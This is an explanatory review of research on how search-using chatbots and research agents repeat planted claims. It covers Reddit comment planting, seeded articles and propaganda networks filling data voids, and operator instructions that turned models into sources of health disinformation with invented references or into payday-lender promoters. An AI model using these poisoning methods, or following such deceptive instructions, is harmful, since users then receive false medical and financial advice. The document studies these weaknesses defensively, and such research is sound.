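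Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6 percent of runs. Its report named the item in 50.6 percent of those runs, or 30.7 percent of all runs.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation, all runs | Mention, exposed runs only | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents retrieved the planted text in 57 to 76 percent of runs and cited it in 38 to 51 percent of reports. The first range is the exposure rate. The second is actually the share of reports that mentioned the fictitious item, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, 34 to 61 percent of reports cited the page and 22 to 37 percent named the item.

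Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, so whether it cited the page depended only on whether the search returned it. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of reports that named the item to 41 percent for Co-STORM, 46 percent for STORM and 33 percent for OmniThink. Altering a whole section of Reddit raised STORM's rate further, to 51 percent, but OmniThink's fell to 20 percent even though it was exposed to altered content more often.

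The length of the added text also mattered. On the Comcast topic, eight words were nearly always enough to get a citation from Co-STORM and STORM, but the agents named the fictitious service in only 15 to 43 percent of exposed runs. With about 21 words, Co-STORM named it every time and STORM in 89 percent of exposed runs. OmniThink did not exceed 50 percent at any length.

This test favours the attacker considerably because it assumes that the search engine's snippet will show the newest comment, when it may show another part of the page. The researchers therefore also gave the agents entire Reddit threads with a planted passage of about 130 words at the very end, the worst position on the page. The threads had a median length of about 1,000 words, and the passage made up at most 4 percent of everything the agent retrieved. With three altered pages per topic, the fictitious item appeared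 in 19 percent of Co-STORM's reports, 31 percent of STORM's and 18 percent of OmniThink's. With three altered snippets, the rates were 41, 46 and 33 percent, even though the planted text was only a tenth as long.

### Cryptocurrency, vacuum cleaners and supplements

The attack worked better on some topics than others. Agents that received a recommendation for a fictitious roadside assistance company passed it on in 45 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 30 percent for a fictitious cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to the American Automobile Association, while a language model is more likely to treat an unfamiliar coin as suspect.

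Co-STORM's results support this to some extent. In the exposed runs about cryptocurrency, it always cited the altered page, but 70 percent of the reports did not mention the coin, so something must have kept the coin out at the writing stage. The other two agents mostly did not cite the altered page, and the text may have dropped out earlier for unrelated reasons. Vacuum cleaners are hardly a suspicious subject, yet Co-STORM and STORM named the fictitious product in only 14 and 18 percent of exposed runs. A question about which of two vacuum cleaners is better may leave little room for a third. With so few questions per topic, none of these differences is very reliable.

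The two supplement topics, muscle building and weight loss, seemed safest. The agents hardly ever received the altered text because few user-generated pages recurred in the search results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate those results.

The results of a second test were less reassuring. After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that promoters were already targeting their forums. In response, the researchers collected 460 questions posted in such forums over the previous two years. The questions were about whether to take a particular compound, whether it was safe, and how much to take. The researchers included only compounds with little or no formal evidence, most of which lacked approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. They ran the questions through Co-STORM and added a short text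 promoting a compound that does not exist.

Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions. It cited the text in 97 cases and named the fake compound in 46, which is 10 percent of all the questions. In one report, it wrote that dissatisfied users had switched to the compound for better results.

The 10 percent is much lower than the 30.7 percent in the main test, mainly because the altered page came up less often (for 21.5 percent of questions, compared with 60.6 percent). When Co-STORM received the altered text, it named the fake compound 46.5 percent of the time, almost as often as it had named fictitious restaurants and apps, and more often than it had named an unknown coin. The two studies overlap here because the questions came from an area of medicine where reliable pages are scarce. An obscure peptide is close to being a data void, and a Reddit thread may be the best-known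 page about it.

### How far the numbers carry

The two 31 percent figures measure different things. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, the user asks about dual-proof login after somebody has told them about it, and any trace of the planted page in the answer counts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for a good restaurant and the agent names one that does not exist. The second outcome is more serious because the user doesn't need to have heard of the restaurant and gets something close to a recommendation. But the pages in the first study were on the live web, where search engines had to find and rank them, whereas the second team inserted its text directly into the results. The second team also chose its target pages from the agents' search records, which an attacker targeting a commercial agent would not normally have.

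*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested live commercial services rather than a simulation. Researchers at Fudan University published articles on platforms that AI search services often cite, then questioned ten services for a week. Eight cited an article about an invented concept within seven days. From the day of a service's first citation onwards, 62.9 percent of the answers about this concept cited an article, and 32.2 percent repeated one of its distinctive invented details. Perplexity cited the articles in 37 percent of its answers but never repeated such a detail. Counting citations alone would overstate the influence of the planted text.

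The effect was much weaker for a matter of opinion that people had already discussed at length online. Only three of the ten services ever cited the article. After they began citing it, 18.8 percent of their answers did so and 3.5 percent repeated its details. Most of the topics that Zhang and colleagues chose are discussed just as widely, so their simulated rates may be higher than a real comment would achieve. The comparison is loose, though, because the Fudan researchers published new articles that had to compete for a place in the results, while the Reddit attack relies on a thread that already has one.

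In the live test, the Fudan team also published 40 posts about a little-known place on its own WordPress site, and no service cited any of them within a week. This seems to contradict Guerra and colleagues, whose new websites got into 29 percent of answers with one page per claim. But those sites had 25 days, their owners had submitted them to Google, and less had been written about their subjects. A new site may need some weeks, and a subject with almost no other coverage, before its content reaches answers.

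Both main studies probably understate some risks, because they used one page per claim and a manipulator could publish several. Chen and colleagues found that apparent agreement among sources makes a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 39 percent of cases when given one false source, and in 77 percent when given three that seemed independent. The studies also used harmless claims, which could have made their results either too high or too low. Chatbots might be more careful with a dangerous medical claim than with a story about red aircraft, but for ethical reasons nobody has published dangerous claims to find out. The fake supplement suggests that one agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, would not have been careful enough, though that model was already old by then.

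The choice of products also limits the results. Guerra and colleagues studied the free versions available to ordinary users. Paid versions often search more, which should help on subjects with many sources but may not help where there are few. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial research agents because that would have required posting false material on the live web, which they considered unethical. Their evidence on those products is therefore limited to the sources those agents cite. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, however, describes the findings as applying to the agents that power tools like ChatGPT.

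The simulation also left out Reddit's moderators. In practice, a planted comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many would. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has spent 20 years detecting and removing manipulated content. Zhang doubted that this would be enough against such short texts, because a fake restaurant recommendation reads like a real one and moderators can't realistically ban restaurant recommendations.

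## Why do web-searching chatbots repeat planted claims, and when do they not?

The planted pages and comments in these experiments contained no commands to the model. Their claims reached answers because the chatbots were working more or less as their developers intended. This section explains the causes in the order in which a chatbot puts an answer together.

### The search begins where the model knows least

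A chatbot usually searches when its training does not supply an answer, so it relies most on web pages for the subjects on which it has the least information to check them against. A page recommending aspirin for babies would contradict a great deal of medical writing in the training data, but nothing there contradicts a page recommending Ulvexa. Guerra and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to recognise an invented story unless it contradicts something well established, such as the shape of the earth.

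The same chatbot can therefore seem careful one week and gullible the next without having become less cautious. Before the team published its pages, ChatGPT denied most of the invented claims because it found nothing about them. Once Google had indexed a page, the page appeared in about four out of ten of ChatGPT's answers.

### What gets a page retrieved

A page can rank well without being true. Before their field test, Guerra and colleagues ran a separate analysis to find out which features help a page rank. They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of puzzles that require a model to search. A typical one asks which football teams played in a match with a Brazilian referee and a certain number of yellow cards. Each puzzle comes with a list of pages relevant to the answer, and ChatGPT's interface showed which pages it had retrieved.

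The team then had ChatGPT mark each page for 15 features and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(odds of retrieval) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₅X₁₅

Each X is 1 if the page has the feature and 0 if it does not. A feature's odds ratio, e^β, is the odds of retrieval for pages with the feature divided by the odds for pages without it, when the other features are equal. A second regression modelled citation in the same way, using only the pages that ChatGPT had retrieved. The table gives the results for 11 of the 15 features, with an asterisk marking those that are unlikely to be due to chance.

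| Feature of the page | Odds ratio, retrieval | Odds ratio, citation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct technical terms | 2.26* | 1.71* |
| Statistics | 2.11* | 1.17* |
| Citations of other sources | 1.34* | 1.22* |
| Safety guidance | 1.25* | 1.20 |
| Summary near the top | 1.00 | 1.32* |
| Plain-language explanations | 0.94 | 0.53* |
| Authoritative tone | 0.91 | 0.75* |
| Named author, organisation or date | 0.88* | 0.91 |
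| Quotation from an expert | 0.87* | 0.89 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67* | 0.58* |
| Repeated keywords | 0.37* | 0.73 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that the odds of retrieval, not the probability, are 2.26 times as high. If a page without technical terms had a 10 percent chance of retrieval (odds of 1 to 9), the same page with them would have about a 20 percent chance, and adding statistics as well would bring it to about 35 percent.

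Guerra and colleagues conclude that concrete, usable evidence helps a page, but polish does not. This is limited reassurance about planted content, because an invented percentage still counts as a statistic. Pages with information about their author, which a careful reader would look for, had slightly lower odds of retrieval.

These are only associations, and they come from one chatbot and an odd type of question. Clumsy writing probably does not help a page in itself. Match reports and tables of records may hold the answers to such puzzles more often than essays do. All the listed pages were relevant to the puzzles, so the analysis did not test whether true pages did better than false ones.

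The features made no detectable difference in the field test. The team included five of them (technical terms, statistics, citations, safety guidance and an early summary) in 46 of its 56 pages and left them out of the other ten. The pages with the features did slightly worse, but by no more than chance would explain. A statistical test ruled out an effect large enough to double or halve the odds of success, though with only ten pages in one group, it could have missed a smaller effect. The result makes sense if these features help a page mainly by putting it ahead of its competitors, since a page in a data void has hardly any competitors.

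The site that carries a page seems to matter more. The Fudan study *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services. Each service repeatedly cited a limited set of sites. The 20 most cited received between 20.5 percent of a service's citations (DeepSeek) and 70.8 percent (Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu). Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, almost 14 times the share that the same sites received from the other services. There may be innocent reasons for this, such as easier access to the company's own pages, but greater accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

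Many of the favoured sites let the public publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms connected with frequently cited sites, and on 15 of them the obstacles were low or moderate. They also wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places, and put one of each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured site got into answers first every time, and the most successful of the articles on the other sites needed 20 posts to appear at all. A site's general standing may be a reasonable clue to quality when its owners choose what appears there, but on an open platform a stranger's post benefits from that standing too.

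### Three pages, or one page three times

Suppose the search has returned only the seller's pages about Ulvexa. A small calculation with made-up numbers gives an idea of how much they should change anyone's mind.

Say that the claim has a 1 percent chance of being true before anyone looks it up, which is odds of 1 to 99. Say also that a page asserting it is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent page multiplies the odds by 5:

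odds after n independent pages = (1/99) × 5ⁿ

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

One page raises the probability that the claim is true from 1 percent to about 5 percent, two independent pages raise it to 20 percent, and three raise it to 56 percent. If two of the three pages copied the other one, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so they add no evidence and the probability should stay at about 5 percent. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will think the claim is more likely true than false.

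The factor of 5 is too favourable to Ulvexa. A seller will praise a product whether or not it is safe, so the seller's page should multiply the odds that the product is safe by a number close to 1, even if the page contains many statistics.

A search's failure to find other pages is also evidence. If doctors recommended Ulvexa for children, a pharmacy, regulator or hospital would probably have mentioned it. Suppose a true claim of this sort would go unmentioned by independent sources only one time in ten, while a false one would almost always go unmentioned. Finding no independent mention then divides the odds that the claim is true by about 10, and the probability after one page falls from 5 percent to about half a percent. This step is difficult for a system that writes its answer from retrieved documents, because nothing in those documents shows that the hospital's page is missing.

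### How models settle disagreements

Developers want a model to follow the pages it retrieves, since retrieval is meant to supply what the model never learned or learned wrongly. Some research aims to strengthen this tendency, as *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) notes. Research on what models do when the retrieved texts disagree is fairly recent. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how the relevance and style of a text affect its influence on a model's answers. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), nobody had yet examined how the source of a retrieved text affects which of the conflicting texts a model follows.

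Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose the detail in table A when neither table had a source. Then they attributed each table to a source and measured again:

preference for A's source = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

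Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

This preference should protect users when an official page and an anonymous post contradict each other. It does not help in a data void, where there is no official page to prefer. It may also be easy to abuse, because the models in the experiment favoured invented newspapers and agencies for having names such as "Melvidra News Press", and anyone can give a website a name like that.

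Repetition reversed this ranking when the researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from a single social media user. The models preferred the user's version. The second copy shifted their preference by 30 points on average, although it added no new source. When the table appeared only once, under the names of two different users, the shift was about 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. In terms of the sum above, their preference depended mostly on the number of copies and very little on the number of sources.

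These were small or medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025, answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested 13 models, some much newer, and got a more encouraging result. Their scenarios contain conflicting reports and state where each came from. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same report changed them by about 6 points. When the second person had instead made a separate observation, the choices changed by 59 points. The same switch from a shared to a separate observation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

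So a good model can distinguish independent sources from copies, at least when the text states which they are. Even then, it may not do so consistently. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, source independence changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by less than one point. Web pages seldom cite what they were copied from. The two agency blogs behind Perplexity's answer about a fictitious "Perspective" update would have looked like independent sources, and Chen and colleagues found that three false sources that only seemed independent were nearly twice as successful as one.

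Models can also recognise the more reliable source without relying on it. In another part of the benchmark, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu swapped the two records and checked whether the model changed sides. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B all identified the more reliable source at least 99 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the better record completely, a shift of 100 points, while GPT-5.4's shifted by 6 points and Qwen3.8-27B's did not shift at all. The scenarios have no official right answer, but it is hard to justify ignoring a record that the model has read correctly.

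Asking a chatbot which sources are credible is a poor way to predict how it will use them. Schuster and colleagues compared what models said about pairs of sources with how they behaved when those sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models did the opposite of what they had said.

A model could also decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues offered the option "Can't be answered", which was reasonable because the two tables were equally plausible and had no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3 percent. Commercial products had a similar weakness in March 2025, when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on news articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately, and that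 the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Those products are now old, but a tendency to answer anyway would explain much of what happens in a data void.

### What the finished answer leaves out

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim and still warn the user about it. In the field test by Guerra and colleagues, only about a quarter of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning, even though a phrase like "not yet confirmed" was enough to count as one. The user's tone affected warnings more than it affected whether the page got into the answer. ChatGPT added a warning to 54 percent of its answers to sceptical questions and 21 percent of its answers to neutral ones. For Gemini the figures were 29 and 6 percent.

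Links do not fully make up for this. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis which found that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. A linked page may therefore not contain the claim, and even if it does, the claim may be false.

Even people who check sources for a living can lose time to such an answer. Justin Elliott, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, was finishing a story when Google's results made him think he had missed something major. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), he traces the problem to a feedback loop between AI-generated answers and the fictional website of a real registered company. The site presented the company as a multinational oil storage business, but its phone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston,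 a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office. Such details quickly expose a fake, but a summary of what the company does would not normally include them.

### Claims that reliable sources already cover

Chatbots are less likely to repeat a false story when the search also returns good reporting, as it probably did when NPR and NewsGuard asked them about foreign propaganda. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots were less likely than ordinary search engines to pass on the falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

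This complicates the complaint that a written answer hides what a list of links would show. A search engine lists a propaganda site next to a news agency and leaves the reader to judge between them, while a chatbot that retrieves both can point out that they disagree and explain which one has the evidence. But combining sources does harm when none of them are good. The AI summaries may have done worse because they must appear together with the search results, which leaves little time for further searches, but that is a guess.

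Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published less favourable findings two days before NPR's story. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, including AI-generated images, stories about wars and supposed quarrels in the royal family. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims.

The errors made before the fact check fit the account given so far, because a fresh rumour is a small data void until somebody investigates it. The later errors are more troubling, since a correction was available and the chatbots still got it wrong. Perhaps their searches did not return the fact check, or returned it among a larger number of pages repeating the rumour. Fake images add another difficulty, because a user may describe one in words that match no article about it.

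The two sets of findings do not strictly contradict each other, since several models can make mistakes while most answers are right. They also come from tests on different material. State propaganda about a war attracts professional reporters in many countries, far more than a rumour about a royal quarrel does. Accuracy seems to depend on whether a reliable page exists and whether the search finds it, which is not guaranteed.

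### Flooding the web, or finding the gaps

The longest-running argument about planted content is over the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, describes more than 190 sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites apparently aimed more to get into language models' training data, a tactic known as LLM grooming, than to reach human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers.

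Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that identified it as disinformation. Their own test used 13 questions. Three concerned broad falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, five came from NewsGuard, and five concerned very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, such as details about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They put each question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

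Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 percent), but the link supported the falsehood in just four of those. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

The distribution of the 34 links is the best evidence for the explanation that chatbots cite the Pravda sites when few other sources cover a subject. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 from the team's own. If millions of articles had shifted what the chatbots generally say about Russia and Ukraine, the links should have turned up for the broad questions too.

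The overall rate of 8 percent depends heavily on the mix of questions, however. The ten narrow questions produced 320 answers, so the rate for them was nearly 11 percent. Almost all the links came from Copilot, which gave 80 of those answers, so it may have linked to a Pravda site in as many as four out of ten of them. The study's *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that the chatbots decided for themselves whether to search, so some of the correct answers to the broad questions may have come from training, with no Pravda page in the context to reject.

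Information gaps and manipulation can occur together, although the study's subtitle attributes the results to "information gaps, not manipulation". Somebody wrote the pages that filled the gaps. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many details that no newspaper has, whether or not it set out to find them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how false stories spread from fringe outlets into the wider web until they fill the available space and AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

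Their results count against the idea that volume alone lets a propagandist change a chatbot's answers on well-covered subjects. They call their study preliminary, and the chatbots they tested in April 2025 have long since been replaced. Guerra and colleagues have since shown by experiment that someone can deliberately fill a gap in coverage with one page instead of millions.

### An invented concept and an invented product

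The Fudan study gives a closer look at the effect of existing coverage because the researchers tested three topics on the same services in the same week: an invented concept, an opinion on a subject already discussed at length, and an invented product. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four of the services that cited the concept (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) work mainly with the English-language web. Of these four, only Perplexity cited the opinion article that week, and none cited the product article.

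The result for the opinion topic was expected, since plenty of other pages were available. Nothing about the product existed online beforehand, so on the simplest version of the data-void account it should have done as well as the concept. But only three of the ten services, all Chinese, cited it within the week. Once they began citing it, they did so in 36 percent of their answers but repeated its invented details in only 5 percent.

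The likely reason is the kind of question asked. A question about what a concept means can be answered only from pages about that concept. The product questions were about what would suit a certain need, how the product compared with others and whether to buy it, and a chatbot can answer much of that from pages about real products. If this is right, whether there is a void depends more on the question than on the name of the thing. The researchers do not claim this much, because the three topics differed in several ways at once.

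The combined figures are less dramatic. Over the whole week and all three topics, the services cited the planted articles in 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers and repeated an invented detail in 7.5 percent. DeepSeek never did either. Another Chinese service, Qwen, ignored the article about the concept throughout but cited those on the other two topics on the first day, which no general theory of data voids would have predicted. The outcome depends partly on which sites a service favours and how quickly it updates its index. An index can also be slow to drop deleted pages. Four days after the researchers had deleted all their articles, Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was still citing the one about the concept.

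### Why trust in retrieved text cannot simply go

Making chatbots rely less on what they retrieve might stop them from repeating planted claims, but it would also leave them unable to report news. Suppose a town's mayor resigned this morning. No model learned about it in training, and the only account so far may be on the local paper's website. A chatbot that gave its training priority over that page would tell people that the mayor was still in office. One that required three independent sources might not report the resignation for days, or ever if nobody outside the town took an interest.

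A model has to let new information replace old, and current models do. In the scenarios of Zhang, Jiang and Lu, changing which of two events happened later moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by almost 100 points, while changing the order in which the text mentioned them had practically no effect. Relying on the later event is right for facts that change, such as who holds an office. But on the open web, whoever writes a page also writes its date, so a planted claim can be made to look like the latest information.

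Giving little weight to new or isolated pages would make a chatbot harder to fool with a planted story, but also harder to correct. When Full Fact publishes an article showing that a popular image is fake, that article is one new page contradicting many older ones.

When only one page makes a claim, a better rule would have the chatbot estimate how much coverage a true claim of that kind would have attracted by now, and from whom. In the earlier calculation, the lack of other sources was strong evidence against the claim about Ulvexa, because a supplement that doctors recommend for children should have been mentioned elsewhere. An hour after the mayor's resignation, the lack of other reports is almost no evidence against it, since no one else has had time to write about it. The chatbot can't make this estimate from the page alone, because it depends on knowledge of the world.

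Some true claims never attract much coverage. An honestly marketed supplement from a small company, for example, may have no more independent pages about it than Ulvexa does. Guerra and colleagues warn that a defence against planted pages could also exclude niche subjects, minority views and emerging ideas. They think that telling these apart from disinformation may ultimately require human oversight.

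## Can instructions alone turn a chatbot into a source of false health advice?

An operator's instructions are in a chatbot's context before the user types anything, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the chatbot to find them, as someone who plants a web page does. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a dishonest operator could do with such instructions. They gave chatbots system instructions to answer health questions falsely, and 88 of the 100 answers they collected were health disinformation.

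### Ten questions, asked twice

The team tested five models through the interfaces that developers use to build their own products: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Grok Beta from xAI and Llama 3.2-90B Vision from Meta. The team instructed each model to give incorrect answers in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. According to the University of South Australia (2025), where Modi works, the team also told the models to include invented references to highly reputable sources.

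The researchers then questioned the chatbots as an ordinary user might. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the ten questions, all common in online discussions. They include whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, whether vaccines are safe, how HIV spreads and whether depression is a real medical condition. The researchers asked each chatbot every question twice, for a total of 20 answers per chatbot.

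GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Grok each gave disinformation in all 20 of its answers, and Claude did so in eight of 20 (40 percent). The chatbots told users that vaccines cause autism, that HIV travels through the air, that certain diets cure cancer, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility. They supported these claims with technical language, fake references and plausible chains of cause and effect.

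The models gave false answers because the operator had told them to, so better sources would not have helped. This was not a data void, since reliable writing about how HIV spreads is plentiful and their training data must have included a great deal of it. The invented references also mislead in a different way from the links in a web-searching chatbot's answer. The link to the seller's page about Ulvexa leads to a real page that makes a false claim. Anyone who looks up an invented reference can discover that it doesn't exist, but the name of a respected source may persuade people not to look.

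With only twenty answers per model, Claude's true rate under these instructions could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent, assuming the answers were independent. The results for the other four models are clearer, but they cover only one set of instructions and ten questions.

The team also tried OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. People can make and share these without programming knowledge, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers built a disinformation chatbot there. They also searched the store and found public GPTs that already seemed to give false health information. Some of the people who made those GPTs may have believed the false information, since plenty of people sincerely think that an alkaline diet cures cancer.

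### Why models follow such instructions

Developers want operators to be able to change how a model behaves. A bank needs a chatbot that discusses only banking, a game studio may need a villain who lies, and a medical school might want a simulated patient who refuses a vaccine for bad reasons. A model that rejected every unusual instruction could not fill any of these roles.

System instructions, which come from the operator, take priority over a user's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues to train models on an explicit ranking that puts the operator's instructions above the user's. This protects an honest operator, such as a bank, from customers who try to talk its chatbot into breaking the rules. It also gives a dishonest operator an advantage over the people who use the chatbot.

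A model can infer the operator's purpose only from text, so it cannot tell whether a simulated patient is being used in a classroom or on a fake clinic's website. But the instructions in the health experiment were to give wrong answers to sincere questions, which leaves little room for an innocent interpretation. Four of the five models still complied every time.

Instructions that seem much less suspicious can also make answers worse. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studied models whose operator told them to maximise profitability, as a company might do without any ill intent. It found that the models more readily accepted experts' reassurances about ambiguous safety problems, rated the problems as less severe and held back recommendations to escalate them. Refusing obvious requests to lie would not prevent this, and refusing every instruction that mentions profit would rule out many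 ordinary businesses.

### Who could be deceived

Dishonest system instructions affect only one chatbot, so the operator has to attract people to it. The seller of Ulvexa could put a "health adviser" on the shop's website, publish it in a store or send parents a link. Parents might trust the chatbot because it runs on a famous company's model. According to GDN Online, Ashley Hopkins, the senior researcher on the health experiment, expects people to exploit such weaknesses for money or to cause harm.

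A member of the public who misleads someone else's chatbot reaches far fewer people than a malicious operator does. If a visitor persuades a hospital's chatbot to recommend garlic for an infection, the visitor can post a screenshot, but the next patient begins a new conversation with the hospital's original instructions. To affect that patient, the visitor would need a way to insert text into the patient's conversation, such as a compromised plug-in. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that commands injected by a third party into medical conversations succeeded in 102 of 108 trials. The hospital is also a victim of such an attack, so unlike a malicious operator, it has good reason to help stop it.

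### Payday loans and expensive flights

The Australian team told models to give false health advice, but no one appears to have published a similar experiment with financial advice. The closest study is by Maier and colleagues, who repeated and extended an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) on advertising in chatbots.

In one part, the system instructions told a general-purpose assistant to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The user then described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten models with publicly downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. Two of those ten, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, date from 2026 and did so in 96 and 97 of 100 trials, respectively.

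The researchers counted an answer as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against such loans would also have counted. After reading 30 random replies, they estimated that the overcount was below 2 percent. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even finding no errors among them would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. The true promotion rates are probably still high.

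When a chatbot recommends a payday lender, everything it says about the loan may be true, and the loan may still be a terrible choice for the user. An operator can therefore use a chatbot against its users without instructing it to say anything false, and such an instruction is harder to recognise as harmful.

Another part of the study suggests that users can partly protect themselves through what they ask for. A travel assistant had system instructions to favour sponsored airlines, whose flights cost roughly twice as much as the alternative. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. When the user also asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. The same request lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 percent to zero, while an operator's instruction to serve only the customer's interests lowered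 it to 26 percent.

The table probably worked because the correct prices were already in the context, and putting them side by side made the sponsored flight hard to justify. A chatbot instructed to lie about vaccines might fill the table with lies. Maier and colleagues did not try the request on the payday loans either. They argue that a person in urgent need of money is in no position to compare offers.

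### One invented detail in a patient's case

A user's question can also introduce false information without anyone intending to deceive. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient descriptions and had physicians check them. Each description contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. The team gave them to six models under three settings and collected 5,400 answers.

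In the study described in Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a model failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out a possible error or left the detail out. This standard is lenient, because a model could pass by ignoring a non-existent blood test without warning the doctor about it.

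Under default settings, the models failed in 66 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 53 percent for GPT-4o to 82.7 percent for a reduced version of DeepSeek. With one added line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44 percent and GPT-4o's rate to 23 percent.

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says the caution cut errors nearly in half. The reduction was larger than that for GPT-4o, but the average was only a third. The team also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, to zero. This made no significant difference, so the mistakes were not just due to chance.

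The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail more often than GPT-4o had, but a single cautionary prompt almost eliminated the problem.

| Model | Failures without caution | Failures with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
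| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors, but only did so once someone suggested that the input might be wrong. By default, it seems to have accepted the user's description as true. That is often reasonable, since a doctor who reports a patient's test result usually has one. But a sincere question can contain a false detail because of a typing error, a misheard symptom, an old mistake copied between records, or a forum post the user believed.

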